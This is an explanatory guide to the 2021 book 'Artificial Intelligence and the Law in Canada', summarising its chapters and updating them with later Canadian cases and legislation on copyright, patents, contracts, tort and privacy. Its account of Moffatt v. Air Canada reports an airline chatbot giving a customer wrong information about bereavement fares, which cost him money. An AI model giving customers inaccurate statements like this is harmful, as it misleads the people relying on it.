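# Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada (2021), a collection edited by Martin-Bariteau and Scassa

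## What the book contains and how to find a question in it

*Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* is a collection of 16 essays on how Canadian law applies to artificial intelligence, where it falls short and how legislators might respond. Florian Martin-Bariteau and Teresa Scassa, law professors at the University of Ottawa, edited it. LexisNexis Canada published it in hardback (xxvii + 422 pages) in March 2021. At the launch, the University of Ottawa described the collection as peer-reviewed and said that the Scotiabank Fund for its AI + Society Initiative and two research chairs had paid for it. The editors dedicated the book to Ian Kerr, an Ottawa colleague and a leading authority on the subject, who died in 2019. Rosalie Abella, then a judge of the Supreme Court of Canada, honoured Kerr in her foreword.

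When *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* came out, the country had seen "relatively little AI-specific litigation or legislation", according to the University of Ottawa's page for the book. The contributors therefore had to reason mostly from older law that was not written with AI in mind. AI has come up more often in court since then. Canadian Lawyer's *AI on trial* counted 388 decisions that refer to AI, though a decision can mention AI without being decided on an AI issue.

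The text is slightly older than the date on the cover. Several authors posted their chapters on SSRN, a free online archive of research papers, in the first days of December 2020, and Alschner's draft, *Legal Analytics* (2020), dates from July of that year. The book is safest read as describing the law around the start of 2021.

### Background: Canadian law and machine learning

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking power between the federal Parliament and the ten provinces. Parliament legislates on crime, copyright, patents and competition (what Americans call antitrust). The provinces legislate on most private dealings, including contracts and compensation for injury, run most health care and oversee the professions. Some subjects fall partly under each. The abstract of *AI and Health Law* (Régis and Flood, 2021) describes a "patchwork" of patient safety and privacy laws across provinces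 and territories. Anyone updating a chapter therefore has to know first which government's statute to look up.

Canada also has two systems of private law. Most of the country uses common law, which judges have built up case by case, while Quebec has a Civil Code. The contract chapter covers both. The abstract of Thomasen's *AI and Tort Law* (2021), on civil wrongs, is organised around the common-law categories of intentional torts, negligence and strict liability, so the analysis may not apply in Quebec.

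The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has been part of the constitution since 1982. It applies to governments but not to private companies, so federal and provincial human rights statutes cover discrimination by employers, landlords and businesses. The main federal statute on personal data in the private sector is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament passed in 2000. Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, would have replaced much of PIPEDA and created the first federal AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. DLA Piper's *Ontario Human Rights Commission publishes Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Tool* (March 2025) noted that federal privacy law would stay the same for the foreseeable future.

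An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while machine learning software derives its rules from data. For example, it can use thousands of old loan files and their outcomes to produce a formula for scoring new applicants. People may be unable to explain that formula in words, and if the old lending was unfair, the formula can reproduce the unfairness. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, came into wide public use in late 2022, after the book was published.

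### The contributors

Twenty-two people wrote the book, and at least ten had posts at the University of Ottawa. Scassa, who holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy there, wrote on data protection, and Martin-Bariteau wrote on contracts with Marina Pavlović. Their Ottawa colleagues included Jennifer Quaid on competition, Colleen Flood on health, Amy Salyzyn on legal ethics, Michael Geist on international regulation and Céline Castets-Renard on Europe and the United States.

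Among contributors from elsewhere, Carys Craig of Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto wrote on copyright, Bita Amani of Queen's University wrote on equality, and Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal wrote on health with Flood. Gregory Hagen, co-author with Scassa of an intellectual property casebook, wrote on patents and trade secrets. Vivek Krishnamurthy wrote on human rights, and Wolfgang Alschner on legal analytics, the study of legal texts as data. The largest team, and the one least confined to law, wrote on violence and abuse: Jane Bailey (law) and Valerie Steeves (criminology) of Ottawa, Jacquelyn Burkell of a faculty of information and media studies, Suzie Dunn of Dalhousie's law school, and Chandell Gosse of Royal Roads University.

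Several contributors have moved, which matters to readers who want to write to them. Jennifer Raso, who wrote on administrative law (the law that controls how government bodies make decisions), was at the University of Alberta when Kent announced the chapter in *Prof. Jennifer Raso publishes chapter on AI and administrative law* (2021). By August 2025 Raso was at McGill, according to the committee list in Tao's thesis, *Fair Process* (2025). Flood is now dean of law at Queen's. Ignacio Cofone, who wrote on judges, is at Oxford. Kristen Thomasen was at the University of British Columbia by 2023, though her SSRN entry still lists the University of Windsor first. Castets-Renard is still at Ottawa but now holds the Canada Research Chair in International and Comparative Artificial Intelligence Law.

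### The plan of the book

The first eight chapters each cover a field of law. Chapters 9 to 11 cover social harms, under the headings of human rights, technology-facilitated violence and equality. Chapters 12 to 14 cover lawyers and courts, and the last two cover law outside Canada.

Nearly every chapter opens with a short overview and a list of key issues, works through the law, and closes with risks and opportunities, gaps in the law and further reading. Katarina Daniels (2021), a law librarian at McGill, wrote in the *Canadian Law Library Review* that the book "could not be organised in a more efficient or effective manner", and she recommended the lists of gaps to policymakers. Readers can now also use these lists to check whether a legislature or a court has filled each gap named in 2021.

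| A question in practice | Chapter | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns a picture that a program generated, and may a developer train software on protected works? | 1. Copyright | Craig |
| Can a firm patent an invention that involves AI, or should it keep the invention secret? | 2. Patents and Trade Secrets | Hagen |
| Does a contract bind anyone if software negotiated or accepted it? | 3. Contract Law | Martin-Bariteau and Pavlović |
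| Whom can an injured person sue when an AI system causes harm? | 4. Tort Law | Thomasen |
| What may a business do with personal data when it builds or uses AI? | 5. Data Protection Law | Scassa |
| Can competition law restrain a firm whose power comes from its data? | 6. Competition Law | Quaid |
| What does a government agency owe people when an algorithm helps it decide? | 7. Administrative Law | Raso |
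| Which rules cover software that reads scans or suggests a diagnosis? | 8. Health Law | Flood and Régis |
| Which human rights can an AI system put at risk? | 9. Human Rights Law | Krishnamurthy |
| What can the law do about deepfake pornography or harmful profiling? | 10. Technology-Facilitated Violence and Abuse | Bailey, Steeves, Burkell, Gosse and Dunn |
| Could the law make programmers build equality in from the start? | 11. "Equality by Design" | Amani |
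| What are a lawyer's duties when using an AI tool, and may the public use one without a lawyer? | 12. Legal Ethics | Salyzyn |
| How far should a judge trust a program's output? | 13. Judicial Decision-Making | Cofone |
| Can software predict how a court will rule? | 14. Legal Analytics | Alschner |
| Could countries agree on binding rules for AI? | 15. International Regulation | Geist |
| How were the European Union and the United States approaching AI in 2021? | 16. The Law in the EU and the US | Castets-Renard |

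A few subjects are in chapters where a reader might not look for them. Going by the abstracts, chapter 1 covers automated copyright enforcement online, and the running example in chapter 6 is a settlement between Facebook and the Commissioner of Competition that has a lot to do with privacy. Other questions need two chapters. For example, if an agency cut off someone's benefits because of a biased score, they can start with chapter 7 for the procedure, then read chapter 9 or 11 for the discrimination.

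### Why the editors did not define AI

Martin-Bariteau and Scassa treat AI as a "general concept" and do not define it strictly, because they believe "the rule of law is better served by governing behaviours and actions", as Daniels quotes from the introduction. On this view, a lender that unfairly refuses someone a loan should be held responsible whether it used a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk.

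A statute on AI can't be so relaxed, because it has to specify what its duties apply to. AIDA's definition, which Thomasen (2023) reproduced in the talk *Equity Concerns in the Legal Regulation of AI in Canada*, covered any system that works at least partly autonomously, processes data related to human activities through "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique", and generates content or makes decisions, recommendations or predictions. Because the list of techniques ends with "or another technique", it excludes almost nothing, which rather supports the editors.

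Their choice still has a drawback, because contributors can mean different things by the same word. The abstract of Martin-Bariteau and Pavlovic's *AI and Contract Law* (2021) concerns contracts made or carried out by "automated systems", which can include software that does not learn. According to the abstract on the University of Oxford's page for *AI and Equality by Design*, Amani's proposal is aimed at "machine-learning algorithms and predictive analytics". A conclusion from one chapter may therefore not apply to the technology discussed in another.

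Daniels thought that defining AI loosely would spare readers competing definitions and better protect the book from obsolescence as the technology advances. The first advantage seems right. The second was a prediction, made in the year of publication, and it can hold only for the subject matter. A tight definition would have dated the book faster, but a chapter on a statute still goes out of date when Parliament amends the statute.

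### What is missing, and two books that help

Daniels also noted that criminal law, labour and employment law, and evidence have no chapters of their own, though one might have expected them. The editors left these subjects for future editions and suggested that the existing chapters cover some related material.

Criminal justice questions are covered mainly in Chapters 10 and 13. As Daniels pointed out, Chapter 13 is the natural place to look for sentencing tools. Chapter 10 deals with abuse that may also be criminal, such as sexual deepfakes, but *AI and Technology-Facilitated Violence and Abuse* (Bailey, Burkell and colleagues, 2021) states in its abstract that the response must go beyond criminal law reforms aimed at "bad" individuals. Neither chapter is a guide to defending someone against AI evidence.

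*Litigating Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Jill Presser, Jesse Beatson and Gerald Chan, is much closer to that. Its publisher, Emond, presented it in *From the minds of Canada's leading law and technology experts* (2021) as a book for litigators on evidence, lawsuits over AI products, and the use of AI by courts, tribunals and government agencies. Beatson mentioned bail, sentencing and hiring among the decisions it covers. A reviewer for Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, called it indispensable for lawyers who face these issues in practice.

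The other 2021 book, *Leading Legal Disruption*, is a Thomson Reuters collection by Giuseppina D'Agostino, Aviv Gaon and Carole Piovesan. It covers how lawyers should change the way they work and deliver services as AI spreads. It suits a firm deciding what to do about AI better than a student who wants to know what the law is.

### Getting hold of the text

The hardback cost $195 in 2021. In spring 2026 the bookseller Wildy still listed it, with shipping in four to six days and the price available on request. The publisher's shop page, LexisNexis Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, recommends the book to anyone interested in "AI and the associated privacy law issues". That describes it poorly, since only one of its 16 chapters is on data protection.

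In its November 2020 notice, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* (2020), the Cyberjustice Laboratory promised print and electronic versions for early 2021, along with a version on Quicklaw, LexisNexis's Canadian research database, and free access in early 2022. By the time of Daniels's review, the book was in the LexisNexis Digital Library but had yet to appear on Quicklaw. It was probably added later, because a LexisNexis extract from Martin-Bariteau and Scassa's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, circulated in 2025, reproduces the start of chapter 15 in the layout of an online database. The extract is labelled "1st Ed.", so subscribers will probably find the 2021 text.

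The chapters seem to have been released for free, but they are now harder to find. An older version of the University of Ottawa's book page offered them in open access "below"; the current version has no such line. SSRN is now the best place to look for free copies. Seven chapters (1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 13) have SSRN entries that were revised between 4 and 8 March 2022, about when the open-access release was due, and were still up in June and July 2026. Chapters 10, 14 and 15 have SSRN entries too. The remaining six are worth searching for by title before paying.

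Other repositories are less reliable. The University of British Columbia's entry for Thomasen's *AI and Tort Law* now contains only a notice that the paper "has been withdrawn", while the SSRN entry remains. Page numbers in SSRN copies may also differ from those in the printed book, so anyone quoting from one should check them. For example, the health chapter is 21 pages long on SSRN but runs from page 205 to 227 in print.

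LexisNexis reprinted Cofone's chapter in July 2021 as *AI in judicial decision-making*, in volume 102 of the *Supreme Court Law Review*, second series, pages 21 to 37. A law library without the book may well have the journal. Oxford's repository has held a record of the reprint since February 2026.

### Who has used it

SSRN download counts give a rough idea of which chapters people want. The contract chapter had the most, with 2,981 by 12 July 2026. Craig's *AI and Copyright* (2021) had 2,670 by 17 June, and Thomasen's tort chapter had 2,113 by 19 July. Salyzyn's *AI and Legal Ethics* (2021) had 1,923 by 24 June, and Cofone's *AI and Judicial Decision-Making* (2021) had 1,642 by 6 June. The health chapter and Quaid's *AI and Competition Law* (2021) had far fewer, with 704 by 10 July and 571 by 8 July respectively. Not everyone who downloads a chapter reads it, and these figures leave out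 everyone who used the book itself or a library database.

Scholars cite the book's chapters. For example, *Regulating the Safety of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article in *Healthcare Policy*, cites Flood and Régis for the point that judges will gradually work out who pays when medical AI harms a patient. There is no evidence that courts, law reform bodies or Parliament have cited the book, but public bodies have consulted its authors. Thomasen served on the committee behind a report on AI and civil liability by the British Columbia Law Institute (2024), which proposes law reforms. Craig gave evidence to the House of Commons industry committee on 23 March 2026 (*Addressing Opportunities, Risks, and Regulation of AI in Canada's Strategic Industries*, 2026).

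## Copyright, patents, contract and tort: what the chapters say and what to check

The book's first four chapters cover who owns what AI produces, who is bound by contracts made using AI, and who is liable when AI causes harm. Copyright has changed the most since 2021 because writers and publishers have sued AI companies.

### Who owns what an AI produces

Copyright protects only original works. Since the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling in *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada*, a work has counted as original only if its author used more than a trivial amount of skill and judgment. A program can produce a picture that would easily meet this test if a person had painted it, but it is hard to say whose skill and judgment went into it. The programmer never had that picture in mind, and the user may have typed only a few words.

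In the abstract of the copyright chapter, Craig discusses the originality test and then the meaning of authorship, concluding that works AI generates autonomously "presently (and rightly) belong in the public domain", where anyone may copy them. A court could accept that this is the current law without agreeing that it is good policy. Craig defended the policy before the House of Commons industry committee in March 2026, saying that copyright exists to encourage people to create, so protecting machine output would be a misplaced incentive and would discourage human creators.

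This conclusion covers only autonomous output. Cases where a person did some of the work are harder, and one is now before the Federal Court. Ankit Sahni gave an app called RAGHAV a sunset photograph he had taken, chose van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style, and set a value for how strongly to apply it. In December 2021 the Canadian Intellectual Property Office registered the resulting image, SURYAST, with Sahni and the app as co-authors. The office's online system issues certificates instantly and nobody checks the details, so the registration did not amount to an endorsement. The United States refused to register the image, and India registered it but later issued a notice of withdrawal.

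In July 2024, CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, asked the Federal Court to remove or correct the Canadian registration. It argues that an author must be human, that the app has no skill or judgment, and that Sahni's choices were trivial and mechanical. Sahni answers that taking the photograph with an artistic purpose required skill and judgment, and that the app itself contributed to the colours and brushstrokes. He also points out that the Copyright Act recognises non-human "makers" of films. The film argument looks weak, because the Act defines a film's maker as whoever arranges for its production, often a company, and being the maker does not make a company the author.

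Music Publishers Canada (2026), which intervened in July, takes a middle position. It says the app cannot be an author, but people who use such tools sometimes can, depending on how much skill and judgment they contribute. If the court agrees, Craig's conclusion stands, but artists will still need to know how much human work is enough. The court may never rule on this if CIPPIC has no right to bring the case. A February blog post, Excess Copyright's *Does Being Interested In Whether AI Can Be An Author* (2026), questioned whether CIPPIC is an "interested person" with that right. There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026.

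### May a developer train on protected works?

To train a model, developers usually copy many works into a dataset. Copying normally needs the owner's permission, but the Copyright Act excuses "fair dealing", which must both serve a purpose on a list that includes research and be fair. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal survey, cites *Stross v. Trend Hunter* (2020), in which the Federal Court accepted that a company's automated market analysis could be research but found its use of the copyright material unfair.

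In the abstract, Craig calls for wider limits and exceptions so that copyright does not obstruct good practice in building AI. In a submission to a federal consultation, Craig, Michael Geist, who wrote chapter 15, and six others also urged a specific exception for text and data mining, the analysis of large collections by software. Parliament hasn't adopted such an exception. The submission is on Infojustice.

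Craig set out the argument more fully in the March 2026 evidence. Training turns expression into statistical patterns ("meaning becomes math"), and copyright doesn't protect the information in a work, so training may not involve the owner's rights. If it does, fair dealing probably covers most training. Compulsory licensing would favour the richest companies, shut out academics and start-ups, and bring Canadian creators little gain, and it might drive AI development abroad. Craig therefore argues that Parliament should confirm that text and data mining for analysis is not infringement, as the same committee recommended in 2019. Craig thinks that bias, deepfakes and job losses need their own laws, and calls the tendency to use copyright for these problems the "AI-Copyright Trap".

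The first step is the weakest. Language models can repeat parts of their training text almost word for word, so Craig's statement to the committee that an AI system "does not memorize or reproduce the works it processes" is too strong. Someone also has to copy the works into the dataset before training, and Chambers and Partners note that this copying may infringe unless fair dealing covers it. The fair dealing argument is better, but no Canadian court has tested it on a large AI model.

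Creators and publishers want payment. The law firm Siskinds has filed a class action against Meta, alleging that the company's training datasets include literary works copied without consent. Developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and it isn't obvious why the text should be free. Craig's point about start-ups is a good objection to a scheme that charges everybody, but a weaker one to a scheme that exempts researchers and small firms. The government has not chosen between them. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, AI minister Evan Solomon acknowledged in June 2025 that the government supports compensation for creators but said the courts would decide where to draw the line.

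So far the courts have mostly dealt with jurisdiction. A group including The Globe and Mail, CBC/Radio-Canada and the Toronto Star's owner sued OpenAI in Ontario for training ChatGPT on their news, and OpenAI argued that the case belonged in the United States. In *Toronto Star v. OpenAI* (2025), Justice Kimmel held that the Ontario court could hear it, at least against some of OpenAI's companies. Sookman (2025) explained that the ruling left open whether the Canadian Copyright Act covers what OpenAI did. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Brandon Sun's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

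Eleven days later the Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors, *Clare v. Meta* (2026 FC 1457), because Meta had done the copying and training for its Llama models in the United States. The two rulings are consistent, since a court can have jurisdiction over a company and still find that the Act does not cover what it did abroad. OpenAI will presumably still rely on *Clare*. This account comes from Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), a news page run by a seller of writing software, so it is worth reading the ruling and checking for an appeal before using the case.

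If other courts follow *Clare*, the exception Craig wants would matter less than either side has assumed. Companies that train abroad would not need it, and Canadian authors would have to sue them abroad. A licensing rule would mainly affect developers who train in Canada, which supports Craig's worry that such a rule would drive them out.

Other courts will have many chances to disagree. Smart & Biggar, an intellectual property firm, counted at least six proposed class actions in 2025. Authors' suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec, and Meta made the same territorial argument at an October hearing. Mach (2026) reported in *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright* that the online company sued OpenAI in May 2026. In October, four news publishers sued Anthropic in Ontario for allegedly scraping their sites to train Claude, according to PayAuthors'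 *Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sue Anthropic* (2026).

### When the output itself infringes

Suppose a program produces an image very similar to an existing photograph. Copyright forbids copying, but not independently making a similar image. The user may never have seen the photograph, but the developer may have trained the program on it. It is then unclear whether anyone copied the photograph and, if so, whether the user or the developer is liable. Craig's abstract lists independent creation, agency and the allocation of liability as unsettled, and the rulings on training have not resolved them.

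Craig also looks at AI that enforces copyright, and the abstract stresses its growing influence on what people encounter online. A filter can detect 20 seconds of a song in a video, but it is much harder to automate the judgment of whether the use is fair dealing, which depends on why and how the person used the song.

### Patents and trade secrets

Hagen's chapter is best read with the newer rulings, because the patent office has since decided whether an AI can be an inventor.

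Stephen Thaler applied for a Canadian patent on an invention he attributed entirely to an AI system called DABUS. The application was open to the public from April 2020, before the book appeared, but the decision came only in June 2025. The Patent Appeal Board recommended refusal because an AI system is not a valid "inventor" under the Patent Act, and the Commissioner of Patents agreed. The Act allows only the inventor or the inventor's legal representative to apply, so nobody was entitled to apply because Thaler had named no human inventor. According to Mondaq, the board saw patents as a bargain meant to encourage human ingenuity and thought that including machines would be a "radical departure".

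The ruling does not stop a firm from patenting an invention that its engineers made with AI's help. The law firm Miller Thomson, writing before the decision, thought that a person who contributes significantly should qualify as an inventor. A harder case is one where the software proposes a new compound and a chemist merely tests it. The board did not have to decide such a case, because Thaler claimed no human contribution. Lenczner Slaght's *DABUS Down, Not Done* (2025) reported that Thaler appealed to the Federal Court on 5 December 2025. Lawyers expected a ruling in 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December that year.

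Whether anyone can patent AI software is a separate question. Canada generally excludes computer programs and mathematical methods from patents, but *Choueifaty v. Canada* (2020) opened the way for patents on algorithms that make a computer work better, according to the legal directory Lexpert. The Federal Court has since overturned the patent office several times. DLA Piper (2026) describes a case about a computerised card game in which the court told the Commissioner to consider whether the rules, cards and computer were only one element of a new combination. The patent office issued new guidance on 24 March 2026, which is worth reading before using chapter 2 for software patents.

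The alternative to a patent is secrecy. A trade secret needs no registration and lasts as long as the owner can keep it, but it doesn't protect against a rival who works out the same thing independently. Lexpert notes that AI algorithms can qualify and that no Canadian statute specifically governs trade secrets. Trade secrecy also doesn't depend on who the inventor was, so a company can keep an invention secret even if it could not patent it under the *Thaler* ruling. The public then never learns how the invention works, which is a more serious problem when the software scores people for a court.

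### Contract law works, and that is part of the problem

Martin-Bariteau and Pavlovic write in their abstract that AI "does not pose significant challenges to contract law", but also that its growing use calls for "an immediate and profound revisiting" of contract doctrine. These claims can both be true because the first is about whether a contract exists and the second is about whether it treats people fairly.

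Courts generally judge whether people agreed to a contract by what they said and did, so software's lack of intentions matters little. A shop that sets up a program to accept orders has agreed to those orders. Under Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, passed in 2000, a program can form a contract with a person or another program. Martin-Bariteau and Pavlović find that both common law and Quebec's civil law work well for contracts that automated systems draft, negotiate, accept or carry out.

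A lender's software might identify desperate applicants and offer them a higher interest rate in a long standard-form contract. If a borrower clicks "accept", the ordinary rules readily recognise the contract, so a court may well enforce it. According to the abstract, AI amplifies existing injustices of this kind and makes unequal relationships more unequal.

Canadian law gives the weaker party some protection. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that would have made an Ontario driver pay about US$14,500 to start arbitration in the Netherlands. But someone has to bring the case, and a borrower who can't see how the software set the rate may not know there is anything to challenge. This helps explain the chapter's call for transparency and accountability. A good starting point for updating the chapter is the consumer protection statute in the reader's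 province, since Chambers and Partners note that these laws may apply when an AI service misleads consumers or treats them unfairly.

### Tort law and the problem of proof

Tort law is especially important for people who have no contract with whoever harmed them. In the chapter's abstract, Thomasen considers three kinds of claim. Intentional torts cover deliberate harm done with an AI system, such as flying a drone at a neighbour. Thomasen does not expect many of these claims, though they may provide a remedy where other law has none. Strict liability is easier for the injured person, who doesn't have to prove carelessness, but Canadian courts allow it only in specific situations. Most people will have to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused their loss.

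Thomasen warns that deciding whom to sue may be difficult. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the fault could lie with the manufacturer, the firm that trained its vision software or the shop that sent it out. *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, published by the law firm Torys in late 2024, notes that poor design, bad training data and careless use can all contribute to the same accident. The pedestrian also has to prove that someone was careless, though the companies hold the records and perhaps nobody can explain what the robot did. Canadian product liability depends on negligence, so it does not offer the strict liability for defective products that Americans may expect to solve this problem.

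The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) took up the same problems. Thomasen sat on the committee, whose other members included lawyers, an engineering professor and a cardiologist. The committee kept fault as the basis of liability and rejected strict liability. It also decided against treating the AI as the company's agent, because it saw too little difference between that and strict liability. It didn't think a court could sensibly ask whether a machine had behaved like a reasonable person. It thought courts should look at the people instead, and the report lists good practices that can help them do so, such as independent validation, logs and monitoring.

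The British Columbia Law Institute recommends that courts apply a presumption in the injured person's favour when nobody can explain an AI system well enough for that person to prove fault. This would help the pedestrian a good deal, but only after the pedestrian has worked out whom to sue. The report also recommends a new tort for cases where biased AI discriminates in ways that human rights statutes do not cover.

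A legislature or a court would have to adopt these proposals. In February 2026 the federal government published a summary of its consultations on AI strategy, which Chambers and Partners read as a sign of possible new rules on who is liable along the AI supply chain. Most of tort law is provincial, so Ottawa could make only some of these rules. Further questions about liability for medical AI belong with the health chapter.

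### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A small case from British Columbia shows how contract and tort work together. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot answered, incorrectly, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, though its answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

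Existing contract theory could explain how a website sells a ticket, but it was harder to determine which words applied. Air Canada pointed to its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, decided the case in February 2024 under the tort of negligent misrepresentation, which covers financial losses from reasonably relying on someone's careless false statement. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this because the chatbot was simply part of the website. A company must take reasonable care that its statements, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, "are accurate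 and not misleading" (quoted by Torys). Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

This result fits what both abstracts say, but it was an easy case, and the decision does not bind the courts. The chatbot was on the airline's own website, so Moffatt knew whom to sue, and the tribunal could find carelessness without learning how the software worked. The pedestrian hit by a robot would have neither advantage. Moffatt also spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars. Many customers would not do that, which supports Martin-Bariteau and Pavlović's concern about weaker parties.

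*Moffatt* probably isn't a case about generative AI either, although Torys discuss it under that heading. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. A company can correct a fixed answer once it finds the mistake, but with a generative chatbot it knows that some answers will be wrong without knowing which ones. The decision does not settle how much testing or warning would count as reasonable care for a generative chatbot.

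## Privacy, competition, health and AI regulation: what the chapters say and what to check

Privacy, competition and health law depend more on statutes and regulators than contract and tort law do, and a reader of the 2021 text can misjudge where those statutes now stand. Parliament has rewritten large parts of the Competition Act since the book came out. It has also spent six years on privacy and AI bills without passing one, but many articles still online describe those bills as about to become law.

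### Personal data and machine learning

Scassa's data protection chapter is one of the six without an SSRN entry. It should be less out of date than most of the other chapters, because PIPEDA, the federal data protection statute, is still in force.

PIPEDA protects information about an identifiable individual. A business generally needs consent to collect this information, must state its purpose for collecting it, and needs new consent to use it for another purpose. Even with consent, the purpose must be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

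These rules work better for a form that a customer fills in than for machine learning. Suppose a shop keeps purchase records to handle refunds, and a program later finds that the records predict who will miss a loan payment. The customers never agreed to that use, and the shop couldn't have told them about it when they made their purchases. It is also unclear whether the prediction, which no customer supplied, counts as the customer's personal information. If the shop removes the names before training, PIPEDA may not apply, though someone might still match the records to people.

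The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada raised these difficulties in 2020, while the contributors were writing. In its proposals for reform, it discussed the rule that limits a business to the purpose it first stated. In November it added that long, legalistic policies make consent a poor safeguard, and it asked for proactive inspections of businesses.

Parliament has not acted on this, but courts and regulators have settled a few points. Clearview AI collected photographs of faces from public websites for a face recognition service. In 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal supported the view that the company needed consent under the province's privacy statute, even though the photographs were public and the company was foreign. According to Chambers and Partners, the court also read the exception for "publicly available" information narrowly, which should worry anyone who trains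 a model on scraped web pages. In 2025 an Alberta judge held that Alberta's version of the exception was so narrow that it breached freedom of expression, so whether scraping needs consent may depend on the province.

### Six years of federal bills

The government introduced Bill C-11, its first attempt to replace PIPEDA, in November 2020, too late for most of the chapters to cover. The bill would have required businesses to explain automated decisions. Sookman (2021), in *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making*, compared it with a Quebec bill and asked whether privacy law was the right way to regulate such decisions. C-11 died when the 2021 election was called. The next bill reused the name of its main part, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, so a reference to the "CPPA" is ambiguous without a date.

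Bill C-27 followed in June 2022 and proposed a privacy statute, a tribunal and AIDA. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess the risks, reduce bias and publish information about the systems. The Library of Parliament noted that the minister could appoint an AI and Data Commissioner to help enforce it.

Some of the sharpest criticism of AIDA came from the book's editors. Martin-Bariteau and Maroussia Lévesque argued that it "lacks substance" because it left vital terms undefined. In *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, they concluded that it would neither promote a responsible industry nor protect the public. Scassa objected that the bill addressed harm to individuals but neglected harm to groups, and that the commissioner would not be independent of the minister, whose department also promotes the AI industry.

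AIDA also exempted federal government institutions, so it would not have applied to the RCMP or the armed forces. *Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023), a presentation to a conference of law librarians, listed both policing and the military among AI's uses. Sookman (2023) questioned the exemption too, but also asked whether the bill's duties on developers were impractical and its penalties disproportionate. Nobody yet knew which systems AIDA would cover, so critics could call it both too weak and too harsh.

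The government argued that regulations could keep up with the technology better than a statute could, and it promised about two years of consultation before the rules took effect. In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing. The change was sensible, but in proposing it he conceded the critics' main point. A committee was still working through the privacy part when the Governor General prorogued Parliament in January 2025, ending the session.

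*Artificial intelligence and competition*, a discussion paper from the Competition Bureau Canada, uses AIDA's definition of AI as an example, but that definition is not law.

In June 2026 the government changed course. Its new strategy, *AI for All*, favours targeted laws over a general AI statute, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Two bills followed within days. Bill C-34 would ban children under 16 from social media, put safety duties on platforms and chatbot services, and set up a Digital Safety Commission. Bill C-36 would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA.

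C-36 would address some of the problems in the shop example. It would treat inferences about a person as personal information and let people ask for human review of automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Administrative penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and penalties for offences could reach 5% of revenue. But the bill leaves the test for anonymised data largely to regulations. It also never mentions "surveillance pricing" (charging customers different prices based on their personal data), although the government promoted the bill as an answer to that practice.

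In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, Geist (2026) calls C-36 a credible privacy law but expects it to take effect only in 2030 or 2031, because the bill moves oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to the Digital Safety Commission, which doesn't exist yet. Geist's timetable is an estimate, though officials said the commission could take up to 18 months to set up after the bill becomes law, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*.

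The Canadian Civil Liberties Association is harsher, objecting in *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* that many of the supposed benefits merely restate what the law has required for 25 years. The objection is fair on pricing, since PIPEDA already limits businesses to appropriate purposes, but the right to human review is new.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. MPs were still hearing evidence on C-34 on 1 December, including from the Privacy Commissioner (Collins, 2026, *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*). In late August, the official record for C-36, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed no debate since the bill's introduction. C-36 has a better chance of passing than C-27 did, because the Liberals now have a majority, which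 they lacked when C-27 stalled. PIPEDA still applies until C-36 takes effect.

### Quebec's Law 25 and Ontario's statutes

Quebec moved faster, passing Law 25 in September 2021, six months after the book appeared, and bringing it into force in stages up to September 2024. For Quebec, the current statute is a better starting point than the chapter.

A panel that included Scassa discussed Law 25, which isn't an AI statute, as a "de facto AI governance framework" (slides in Gratton, Kosseim and colleagues, *Bridging the Gap*). The description fits because most AI that affects individuals uses personal data. Since September 2023, a business has had to tell people when it makes decisions about them using only automated processing. Law 25 is less useful when a system harms people without using their data, for example when a robot runs into them.

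Ontario has no general privacy statute for the private sector, so PIPEDA covers most of its businesses. Since January 2026, the Working for Workers Four Act, 2024 has required Ontario employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job postings any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. If the AI rejects applicants, the Act doesn't entitle them to know why.

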